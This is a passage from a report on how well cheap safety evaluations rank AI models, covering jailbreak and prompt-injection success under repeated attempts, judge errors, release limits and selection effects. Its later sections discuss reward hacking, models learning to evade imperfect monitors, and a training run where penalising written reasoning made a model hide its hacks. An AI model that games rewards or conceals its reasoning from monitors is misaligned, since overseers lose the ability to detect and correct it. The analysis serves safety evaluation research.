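With $K = 1$, this is the average of the $p_i$. With a large $K$, it is roughly the share of prompts with $p_i$ above $1/K$, because the attacker nearly always breaks prompts well above that level and rarely breaks those well below it. A thousand-attempt test therefore compares models by roughly the share of prompts that fail more than once in a thousand tries, not by their average failure rate.

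Suppose each model's prompts are sorted from most to least vulnerable. If one model has a lower failure probability than the other at every position, its $F(K)$ is lower for every $K$, so the ranking can't reverse. Models A and B don't meet this condition because A is worse over the first 2% of positions and better over the rest.

Angell and colleagues observed a crossing in real models. They sent each of five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they first took the one answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The figures are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

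| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when they answered each request once. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed at about 1,000 samples per request. The other nine pairs of models had the same order in both columns, so even a single answer per request ranked the models well here. That was partly luck, since the single-answer rates for the last four models come from only five, five, three and one harmful answers.

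The order also held in some recent prompt injection figures that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On one attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%. If Sol failed 3.1% of the time in every scenario, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, so its failures are probably concentrated in some scenarios, as model A's are. This doesn't change the order because the differences between these models are so large that a single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 against Opus 5.

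Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. Nguyen and colleagues asked a model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 50%, 80% and 100% according to three automated judges, and about 42% according to manual inspection. If a judge makes more false alarms on one candidate than on another, many attempts can reverse their order even though the judge is accurate on single answers.

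A fair comparison therefore has to give every model the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing a single-attempt rate with a best-of-392 rate to comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting the results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the number that looks best. It also notes that how risk grows with more attempts depends on the kind of attempt. Near-copies of one prompt add less risk than varied prompts, and risk grows differently when an attacker learns from each refusal.

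### A safe average and an unsafe category

A model with a good average can also have a dangerous weakness in one area. The three invented models below have different failure rates in four categories of harm.

| Model | Fraud | Hate | Self-harm | Weapons | Average | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Y | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Z | 1% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

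A surrogate that reports exactly half of each average ranks the models X, Y, Z, which is the correct order by average. The order by worst category is Y, Z, X. The surrogate therefore ranks first the model that is worst by this measure, and it orders only one of the three pairs correctly. The invariance argument doesn't apply, because no strictly increasing function turns these averages into these maximums.

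Real models can be safe on average but fail often in one area. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the six models with the highest average scores gave safe responses to more than 83% of prompts overall, but none did so for more than half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. Twelve of the twenty models had a perfect score in at least one area. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested models' responses to people in a mental health crisis. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful responses less than 1% of the time in every category except self-harm, where the rate was 1.92%. Grok-4-fast's rates were 17.51% for self-harm and 14.04% for risk-taking.

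A new version can also improve in one category and get worse in others. When experts guided the attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A team that used biology as its cheap test would have concluded that Grok 4.5 was safer.

The contrast can be even larger between settings. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

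The worst case can also depend on how someone phrases a request. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each harmful question in 25 ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million tries and Llama-3.1-8B about once in eight million. With the most harmful rewording for each model, the estimates were 19% for Phi-4 and 28% for Llama, so the ranking reversed. This is only one question, and estimates of such small probabilities are imprecise, but it shows that we may learn little about the worst wording by testing only the original.

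Ranking models by their worst measured category makes them look less safe than they are, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in each of ten categories, and a team tests it on 50 prompts per category. The measured failure rate in its worst category will average about 5.4%, so the model will look nearly as bad as one that actually fails on 6% of prompts in one category. A team that cares about the worst case needs many more prompts per category than it would need to measure the average, or a separate test of the categories that look worst.

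### Forecasting success after many attempts

If the order depends on the number of attempts, a team might hope to forecast success after many attempts from the results of a few. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that the probabilities $p_i$ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the attack success rate after $N$ attempts is then approximately

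$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts already made. The parameter $\alpha$ is small if many requests almost never succeed, and the success rate then rises slowly.

The formula can predict that two models will swap places in a safety ranking as the number of attempts grows. Suppose attackers have broken one model on 60% of requests and another on 50% after 100 attempts per request, and the fitted values of $\alpha$ are 0.3 and 0.7. At 1,000 attempts, the formula gives about 80% for the first model and 90% for the second.

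Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three kinds of attack, two models and two judges on 159 harmful requests. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, which again produces ties at zero.

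The study measures how accurately SABER predicts each model's risk, not whether it ranks the models correctly. But its results allow six comparisons between the two models, one for each combination of attack and judge. SABER orders the models correctly in five of them. The simpler method does so in all six, even though its average error is seven times as large. SABER's one mistake is in a comparison where the models differ by only 0.6 points, so these results don't show that the simpler method is better at ranking.

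Feng and colleagues also found that the more successful of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in the prompt was less successful on one attempt than adding suffixes written by a specially trained model, but more successful by 15 attempts. Testing candidates with the attack that works best on the first try may therefore miss the attack that a persistent attacker would prefer.

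Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a beta distribution, but spend more attempts on the prompts with the fewest successes, because those prompts determine how the success rate changes after many attempts. Their forecasts had lower squared error than earlier methods on jailbreak, mathematics and programming data. An older method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues don't report whether their forecasts rank models correctly, and they couldn't check probabilities below about one in 10,000 because they had only 10,000 attempts per prompt.

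Both methods assume that attempts on a prompt are independent and equally likely to succeed, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

### Forecasting the worst request

Another kind of forecast deals with new requests instead of repeated attempts at old ones. A developer may test a thousand requests and then release a model that receives a hundred thousand, some of which will be more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how dangerous the worst of these requests will be.

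They first estimate the probability that each test request draws out the harmful behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of requests, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Ordinary testing of the first 1,000 requests might not have produced a single harmful answer.

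Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes and models they tried, this fell to 72%, and some misses were so large that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

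They also ran one test of ranking, but it compared attackers rather than models. With a fixed budget, a team could generate many attack requests with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and the forecast had to predict which option would find the more dangerous request. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

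Candidate models may differ by much less than a factor of ten. An error that large could easily reverse the order of two models whose worst requests differ by a factor of two, unless the errors were similar for every candidate. Testing all the candidates on the same requests might make their errors more similar, but nobody has shown that it does.

Angell and colleagues similarly forecast the worst case, using their estimates from unsafe copies. They took 7,725 reworded requests, made estimates for 30% of them, and used these to predict the chance that a sample from the rest would include a request above a given level of risk. The predictions were close to the actual values, but each one also covers only a single model.

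A direct test of ranking would need little new data. Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts per prompt, covering three to six models per dataset. Someone could forecast each model's success rate from the first 100 attempts, rank the models by those forecasts, and compare that ranking with the one based on all 10,000.

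## When must the predicted score itself be accurate?

A surrogate that ranks every candidate correctly can still lead a team to release an unsafe model, because even the safest of forty candidates may be unsafe. A team also needs accurate scores when it weighs safety against capability, decides which model to test next, or tells others how safe its model is.

### A limit on release

Surrogate 1 ranked the six invented candidates perfectly, but most of its scores were far too low. Suppose the team may release only models with an attack success rate below 3%. Only candidate A, with a true rate of 2%, should pass, but B, C and D would also pass on Surrogate 1's scores, even though their true rates are 5%, 9% and 14%.

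The surrogate classifies candidate $i$ correctly when $s_i$ and $y_i$ fall on the same side of the limit $L$. An error can change the decision only if it moves the score towards the limit by at least $|y_i - L|$, the candidate's true distance from the limit. Surrogate 1 scores F 20 points too low, but F still fails easily because its true rate is 60%. For a model with a true rate of 3.5%, an error of just over half a point could change the decision.

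If the order is right, the team only needs to find where the limit lies on the surrogate's scale. For Surrogate 1, this is somewhere between 0.2% (A's score) and 0.5% (B's). The team can find it by running the full evaluation on the candidate in the middle of the ranking, then on the one in the middle of the half that contains the limit, and so on. With forty candidates, this takes at most six full evaluations. A team that wants only the safest model needs just one full evaluation, because if the top candidate fails, all the others must fail too. A few ranking mistakes near the limit can make both shortcuts fail.

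### How engineers handle limits

Engineers call this kind of limit a constraint. A designer might want the lightest beam that can carry a given load, just as an AI developer might want the most capable model with an attack success rate below 5%. *Data-driven decision-focused surrogate modeling* (2023) points out that building a surrogate for constraints is essentially a classification problem. *A Decomposition Approach to Solving Numerical Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) gives the example of a support vector machine that learns only from whether earlier designs met the constraints. Such a classifier doesn't need to predict scores, or even rank designs on the same side of the limit.

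The surrogate has to be most accurate near the limit, because the best design often lies there. Bagheri, Konen and Bäck (2016), in *Online Selection of Surrogate Models for Constrained Black-Box Optimization*, used 24 standard test problems, 13 of which have only upper or lower limits. In ten of those 13, the best design lies exactly on at least one limit. They fitted a separate surrogate to the objective and to each constraint, and repeatedly reselected the type of surrogate based on its error on the most recently evaluated designs. The usual check uses all the evaluated designs, so designs far from the best one would have influenced the choice. Choosing surrogates by recent error improved the algorithm's overall performance.

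Engineers can also add a safety margin. *Solving the G-problems in less than 500 iterations* (2015) describes an algorithm called COBRA, which in effect accepts a design only if

$$s_i + \varepsilon \le L$$

With a limit of 5% and a margin $\varepsilon$ of 1 percentage point, a model would need a surrogate score of 4% or lower. COBRA halves the margin after enough of the designs it accepts meet the real constraints, and doubles it after enough of them violate those constraints.

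Another way to improve the surrogate is to run true evaluations on designs near the limit. *On Bayesian Search for the Feasible Space Under Computationally Expensive Constraints* (2020) found that this usually makes the classification more accurate. Testing the designs most likely to pass is less informative, because they tend to be far from the limit.

### Limits in current rules

China sets absolute limits for generative AI services. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

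The standard tests the 90% limit with both an expensive evaluation and a cheap one. People check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, software such as a keyword search or a classifier also checks the answers to at least 1,000, and both results must reach 90%. If the software misses half of the bad answers, a model with 18% bad answers passes the automated check at 91% and fails only the manual check.

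Even with a perfect judge, the decision can be wrong when a model's true rate of acceptable output is near the limit, because the questions are a sample. With 1,000 questions, a model with a true rate of 80% will almost certainly fail, and one at 95% will almost certainly pass. But a model at 89% passes about 17% of the time, and one at 91% fails about 12% of the time.

Some developers' rules set no numerical threshold. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its replacement, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), instead requires the company to judge that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must quantify that margin, taking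 into account gaps in their evaluations and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

A rule could avoid the need for accurate scores by requiring only that a new model be no more dangerous than existing ones. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing each model with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. An absolute limit can rule out every available model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that, as of June 2026, the expected cyberattack harm from the most advanced models is above its acceptable range when the public can use them, and clearly below it only when use is internal. The paper describes its calculation as illustrative, but if it is right, ranking these models would not identify one that is safe to release publicly.

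### When a filter lets unsafe outputs through

Developers often filter out the options that fail a limit and then choose the best of the rest. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when the filter makes mistakes. In their setting, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and the system discards those that a safety classifier scores below a threshold. A reward model, which predicts how good a response is, then picks the best of the remaining responses. They call it safety hacking when the chosen response passes the classifier but is unsafe.

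They illustrate this with an artificial example that has three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share | Classifier's safety score | Passes at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | 0.95 | Yes |
| Unsafe, missed by the filter | 1% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Unsafe, caught by the filter | 60% | 0.05 | No |

The classifier scores every safe response above every unsafe one, so its order is right. But the threshold of 0.8 is too low and lets unsafe responses through. A threshold of 0.92 would stop them all.

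Only about one in forty of the responses that pass is unsafe, but the reward model's errors are much larger for unsafe responses, so it sometimes greatly overrates one. The more responses there are to choose from, the more likely an unsafe one is to get the highest reward. The system chose an unsafe response 2.3% of the time when it had one response to choose from and 99.96% of the time when it had 8,192. When Wachi and colleagues made the errors equally small for safe and unsafe responses, the rate fell to zero by 32 responses.

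They then tested real models on 714 harmful prompts. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses, Llama Guard 3 filtered them with a threshold of 0.95, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A response counted as unsafe if a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, labeled it unsafe. The rates below leave out cases where no response passed the filter.

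| Responses to choose from | Reward model | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver | 9.1% |
| 256 | Beaver | 13.4% |
| 256 | Skywork | 6.8% |

With 256 responses, cases where no safe response passed the filter accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe-choice rate with either reward model. In the remaining cases, the system chose an unsafe response even though at least one safe response had also passed. Among the responses that passed, Beaver tended to give its highest rewards to unsafe ones and Skywork to safe ones. The same filter with the same threshold therefore led to twice as many unsafe choices with Beaver as with Skywork.

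Wachi and colleagues also tried a selection method that limits how strongly the system favours responses with high rewards. The method kept the rate of unsafe choices closer to that of a random choice among the responses that passed. This helped with Beaver, but with Skywork the method chose unsafe responses more often (8.7% of the time) than simply taking the highest reward did.

This study is about choosing responses, not models, so a developer can't use its rates to estimate how often it would release an unsafe model. But a team that removes every candidate above a safety limit and then picks the most capable of the rest faces the same problem. Suppose twenty candidates pass, two of them wrongly. A random choice among the twenty has a 10% chance of being unsafe, but if the two unsafe models are also the most capable, the team will choose one of them. This could happen if, for example,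 models that refuse less also do better on capability tests. Unlike a system that has to answer a user immediately, the team has time to run the full evaluation on its choice before release.

### Weighing safety against capability

A team may accept slightly more harm in exchange for a much more capable model. Suppose the team subtracts each model's harm score from its capability score and picks the model with the higher result.

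| Model | Capability | True harm | Result | Surrogate's harm score | Result with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Y | 70 | 5 | 65 | 6 | 64 |

With the true scores, the team picks X. The surrogate correctly ranks X as more harmful than Y, but it exaggerates the difference, so the team picks Y.

In general, if $c$ is capability, $h$ is harm and $w$ is the weight the team gives to harm, it should pick X when

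$$c_X - c_Y > w\,(h_X - h_Y)$$

The gap between the harm scores has to be about right, but the scores themselves don't have to be exact. Here the weight is 1 and X is 10 points more capable, so X wins if it is less than 10 points more harmful. The true gap is 5 points, but the surrogate gives 24, so the team picks Y. A surrogate that added 20 points to both harm scores would leave the gap and the choice unchanged. One that tripled both harm scores would widen the gap to 15 points, which has the same effect as tripling the weight, and the team would pick Y.

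The same difficulty arises when engineers turn a limit into a penalty. *SMC-ES* (2026) notes that evolution strategies widely use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the objective for each broken constraint. *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian for Blackbox Constrained Optimization* (2014) recommends fitting separate surrogates to the objective and the constraints, then combining their predictions. A single surrogate for the total would have to learn a formula the engineer already knows. But the penalty depends on how far a design is over the limit, so the predicted values still matter. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) adds that the method needs constraint measurements without noise, which rules out a measured attack success rate.

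### Comparing one objective at a time

Pareto dominance compares models without combining their scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X is more capable and Y is less harmful. A third model with capability 65 and harm 12 would be worse than X and Y on both objectives, so the team could discard it.

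Each of these comparisons needs only the order on one objective, so any strictly increasing change to the harm scores does not affect the result. *A Comparison-Relationship-Surrogate Evolutionary Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization* uses this property to determine which designs dominate others from predicted comparisons alone.

Removing dominated models usually still leaves several to choose from. If forty candidates have unrelated scores on two objectives, about four are undominated on average. With three objectives, about ten are left, and there are usually more when the objectives conflict. To choose among them, the team has to decide how much capability is worth how much safety, so it again needs the scores themselves, not only their order.

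The same problem arises when an evolutionary algorithm has to select among designs that don't dominate each other. Some algorithms use the distances or angles between designs' scores to keep the population varied, and the same paper rules these algorithms out for a surrogate that predicts only comparisons. Volz and colleagues broke ties by how much each design added to the region of scores that the population dominated, which also depends on the values of the scores.

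### Choosing the next full evaluation

A team that can afford one more full evaluation could use it on the untested candidate that the surrogate ranks highest. But a candidate with a slightly worse and much less certain prediction may have a better chance of being excellent. Engineers often weigh these two considerations using expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best one so far, counting zero if it wouldn't. If $y_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest true rate so far and a candidate's rate follows a bell curve with mean $s$ and standard deviation $u$, then

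$$\text{EI} = (y_{\text{best}} - s)\,\Phi(z) + u\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y_{\text{best}} - s}{u}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the curve at $z$.

Suppose the best model tested so far has an attack success rate of 6%. The surrogate predicts 5% for candidate G, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 7% for candidate H, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The expected improvement is 1.08 points for G and 1.15 for H, so the team should test H even though its predicted rate is higher.

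If the surrogate halved every predicted score and standard deviation, it would give 2.5% ± 0.5 for G and 3.5% ± 2 for H. The order would be unchanged, but the expected improvements over the measured 6% would be 3.5 and 2.6 points, so the team would now test G. The predicted uncertainty must also be accurate. If the original prediction for H had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4, its expected improvement would be only 0.4 points.

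Other rules for choosing the next test also combine predicted values with a second quantity. For example, *A Constraint Handling Approach with Guaranteed Feasibility for Surrogate Based Optimization* (2021) uses a weighted score of a design's predicted value and its distance from earlier designs. A team that trusts only the order can still run full evaluations from the top of the ranking down, but it can't tell when an uncertain candidate further down would be a better use of the next six days.

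### Telling others how safe the model is

People outside the team need to know how often the model fails, not only that it is the safest of the forty candidates. If a company expected 100,000 harmful requests and relied on surrogate Q's predicted failure rate of 1% when the true rate was 10%, it would prepare for 1,000 harmful answers and get 10,000.

Regulators also ask for this information. The law firm BCLP explains that developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. The report must cover how they identified and analysed the model's risks.

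The chosen model's surrogate score is especially poor to report because of the winner's curse. The team only has to report on the model it releases, so one full evaluation is enough. If that evaluation finds no failures, the team should report the highest failure rate consistent with the result, not zero.

### Can recalibration repair the scores?

Wrong values may be easy to fix. The team could run the full evaluation on a few candidates, plot the results against the candidates' surrogate scores, and use the curve to convert all the other scores.

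This works well if the order is right. Suppose the team fully evaluates B and D from the earlier example, which Surrogate 1 scored at 0.5% and 2%, and finds true rates of 5% and 14%. Candidate C's surrogate score of 1% is between theirs, so its true rate must be between 5% and 14%. A straight line between the two points gives an estimate of 8% for C, close to its true rate of 9%.

The estimate is much less certain for the safest candidate, because there may be no tested model with a lower rate. The order shows only that A's rate is below 5%, so the team has to run the full evaluation on A to find out whether it meets a limit of 3%.

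An increasing curve also can't correct a wrong order. Surrogate 2 scored B below A, so B stays below A after any such conversion. Two models that both score zero on the surrogate get the same converted score, even if one is much safer. The curve gives the average true rate of models with a given surrogate score. If their true rates range from 2% to 10% and average 6%, the curve gives all of them 6%, which is too inaccurate to tell which models are under a 5% limit.

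A team can also recalibrate the judge instead of the final scores. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to do this when a cheap judge has labelled many answers and people have labelled a few. Let $t$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the limit on the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the matching limit on the judge's scale is

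$$\alpha' = f + (t - f)\,\alpha$$

For a judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, a true limit of 5% becomes 7.8%.

The team only has estimates of $t$ and $f$, so the method lowers this limit further to allow for errors in them. It is designed to keep the chance of approving a model over the true limit to a chosen level, such as 5%. If the judge labels 10,000 answers and people label 500, the limit in this example falls from 7.8% to about 6.2%. A model then needs a true failure rate of about 2.9% to have an even chance of passing.

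The team would do better to ignore the judge here. With only the 500 human labels, a model with a true rate of 3.4% would have an even chance. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones, that figure would rise to 3.9%, and the judge would be worth using. Feng, Shen and colleagues derive exact conditions for when a judge helps, and their experiments on three datasets agree with those conditions. They also find that the method would be much better at recognising safe models if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly. In the first example, more labels from the judge would hardly help, because over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

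The correction depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes on the tested model as on the labelled answers. Suppose the team measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to a second model that adds disclaimers to its harmful answers. The disclaimers cause the judge to catch only 40% of those answers. If the second model's true failure rate is 6%, the judge flags about 6.2% of its answers, and the model passes about half the time despite being over the 5% limit.

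Other methods have the same weakness. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also estimates a failure rate from a few expert labels and many cheap ones, and assumes that both samples come from the same source. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is high enough. If its confidence is still too low after a web search, a person decides the case. The method can guarantee a low error rate among the judge's verdicts, but only for cases like those in the labelled data.

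A team that suspects that the judge's errors differ between candidates therefore needs human labels for each candidate. At 500 labels per model, that would be 20,000 labels for forty candidates, or 2,500 for a shortlist of five.

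## Does selecting by a surrogate favour models that fool it?

A surrogate can order 99% of pairs correctly and still almost certainly pick the wrong model. This happens when its few errors are very large and make the affected models look safe, because those models then get the lowest scores and one of them is selected.

### One misread model in a hundred

Suppose a surrogate scores 99% of candidates exactly right but misreads a random 1%, rating them safer than all the others. About 2% of pairs include a misread model. In half of those pairs the misread model really is the safer one, so only about 1% of all pairs are in the wrong order. But the team picks a misread model whenever there is at least one among its $N$ candidates, which has probability

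$$1 - 0.99^N$$

The table compares this surrogate with one that has the same pairwise accuracy but spreads its errors evenly, as in the bell-curve model. The candidates' true attack success rates again average 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a misread model | Average true rate of the pick | Average true rate with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
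| 10 | 10% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 20.0% | 3.8% |

When errors are evenly spread, adding candidates always makes the pick safer. With the 1% surrogate, the pick is safest at about 22 candidates and becomes less safe as more are added. With a thousand candidates, it is no safer than a model picked at random.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The winner's curse is a mild form of it, since the lowest score is too low but still belongs to the best choice. Here the choice itself is wrong, even though nobody built a model to fool the surrogate. For example, the surrogate could score a fine-tuned model as safer than it is because the model adds disclaimers to its harmful answers.

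Re-evaluating the shortlist helps only if the shortlist is longer than the number of misread models. Among a hundred candidates, the surrogate misreads one on average, so a shortlist of five almost always includes some that it read correctly. Among a thousand, it misreads about ten, and all five models on the shortlist are misread about 97% of the time.

The team can also select less strongly. Suppose it sets a limit that only the safest 10% of correctly read candidates meet, then picks at random among all the models that pass. Misread models make up about 9% of those that pass, however many candidates there are, and the pick's true rate averages 12.0%, which is better than taking the lowest score out of a hundred. But if the errors were evenly spread, the pick's true rate would average almost 4 points higher than if the team took the lowest score, and the team can't tell from pairwise accuracy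 which kind of surrogate it has.

### Selecting with a test or training against it

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that using a test for misalignment to choose models is very different from training models to pass it. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. In his example, a developer has a list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

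Suppose the developer saves the test until the end, discards any model that fails, and tries another method. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer trains the models with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so a small change in the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while remaining misaligned. Training moves the weights in small steps towards a lower penalty, so it will probably produce a model that circumvents the test before it produces an aligned one. In the worst case, all 1,000 models pass and only 10% of them are aligned. MacDermott presents the 50% as following mathematically from the set-up and the 10% as a likely guess about how training behaves.

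Suppose two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and both test for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. One of them stops strangers in the street, and the first to translate it probably does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

A team choosing among forty finished checkpoints is in the first position if nobody used the test to train them. But the 50% applies to a model that passes. A team that picks the best of many scores also needs the test to be reliable among the very highest scores, where the misread 1% would be.

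Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives in training of the second kind. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, if breaking the rule adds $g$ to the reward, the monitor catches it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $c$, then breaking the rule pays when

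$$g > q\,c$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, violations increase the model's expected reward if the monitor catches fewer than 20% of them. If it catches 30% of clumsy violations and 10% of subtle ones, training discourages the clumsy ones and rewards the subtle ones. Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe because the model gets better at evading the monitor. A better monitor raises the detection rate $q$, but the model can then learn to evade that monitor too.

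### A penalty on written reasoning

Google measured something like this in a small training run where a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run is described in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

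| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that indicate hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If a team had used the reasoning as a surrogate to compare the first and last checkpoints of this run, it would have ranked them in the wrong order. The last checkpoint would have looked much safer, although its solutions showed more signs of hacking. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled.

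In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its hacks, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking. The evidence also comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

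Training against an imperfect grader doesn't always have such effects. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for "reward seekers", models that come to care about whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. The test teaches a model what its grader favours and what another authority favours, such as its users or the law, then measures which of them the model tries to satisfy. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

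### When discarding failures isn't enough

MacDermott's 50% depends on having a fairly good test and enough aligned models. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned, as MacDermott concedes. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance from 1% to 56%, but only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and seven tests that share a judge probably don't.

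Another objection is that the candidates aren't independent. Forty checkpoints from one training run may well be all aligned or all misaligned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, and the team tests them one at a time until one passes. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If one model fails before another passes, the chance that the passing model is aligned is 10%, and if two fail first, it is 1.2%. A team that ignored the failures would be far too confident in the model that passed.

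If the forty models are either all aligned or all misaligned, the number of passes is more informative than any single result. About 36 should pass if all are aligned, and about four if none is. But the test can't help the team choose a model, because none is better than the others.

A published reply to MacDermott makes the opposite point, that some tests are more useful in training than in selection. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes the test, then

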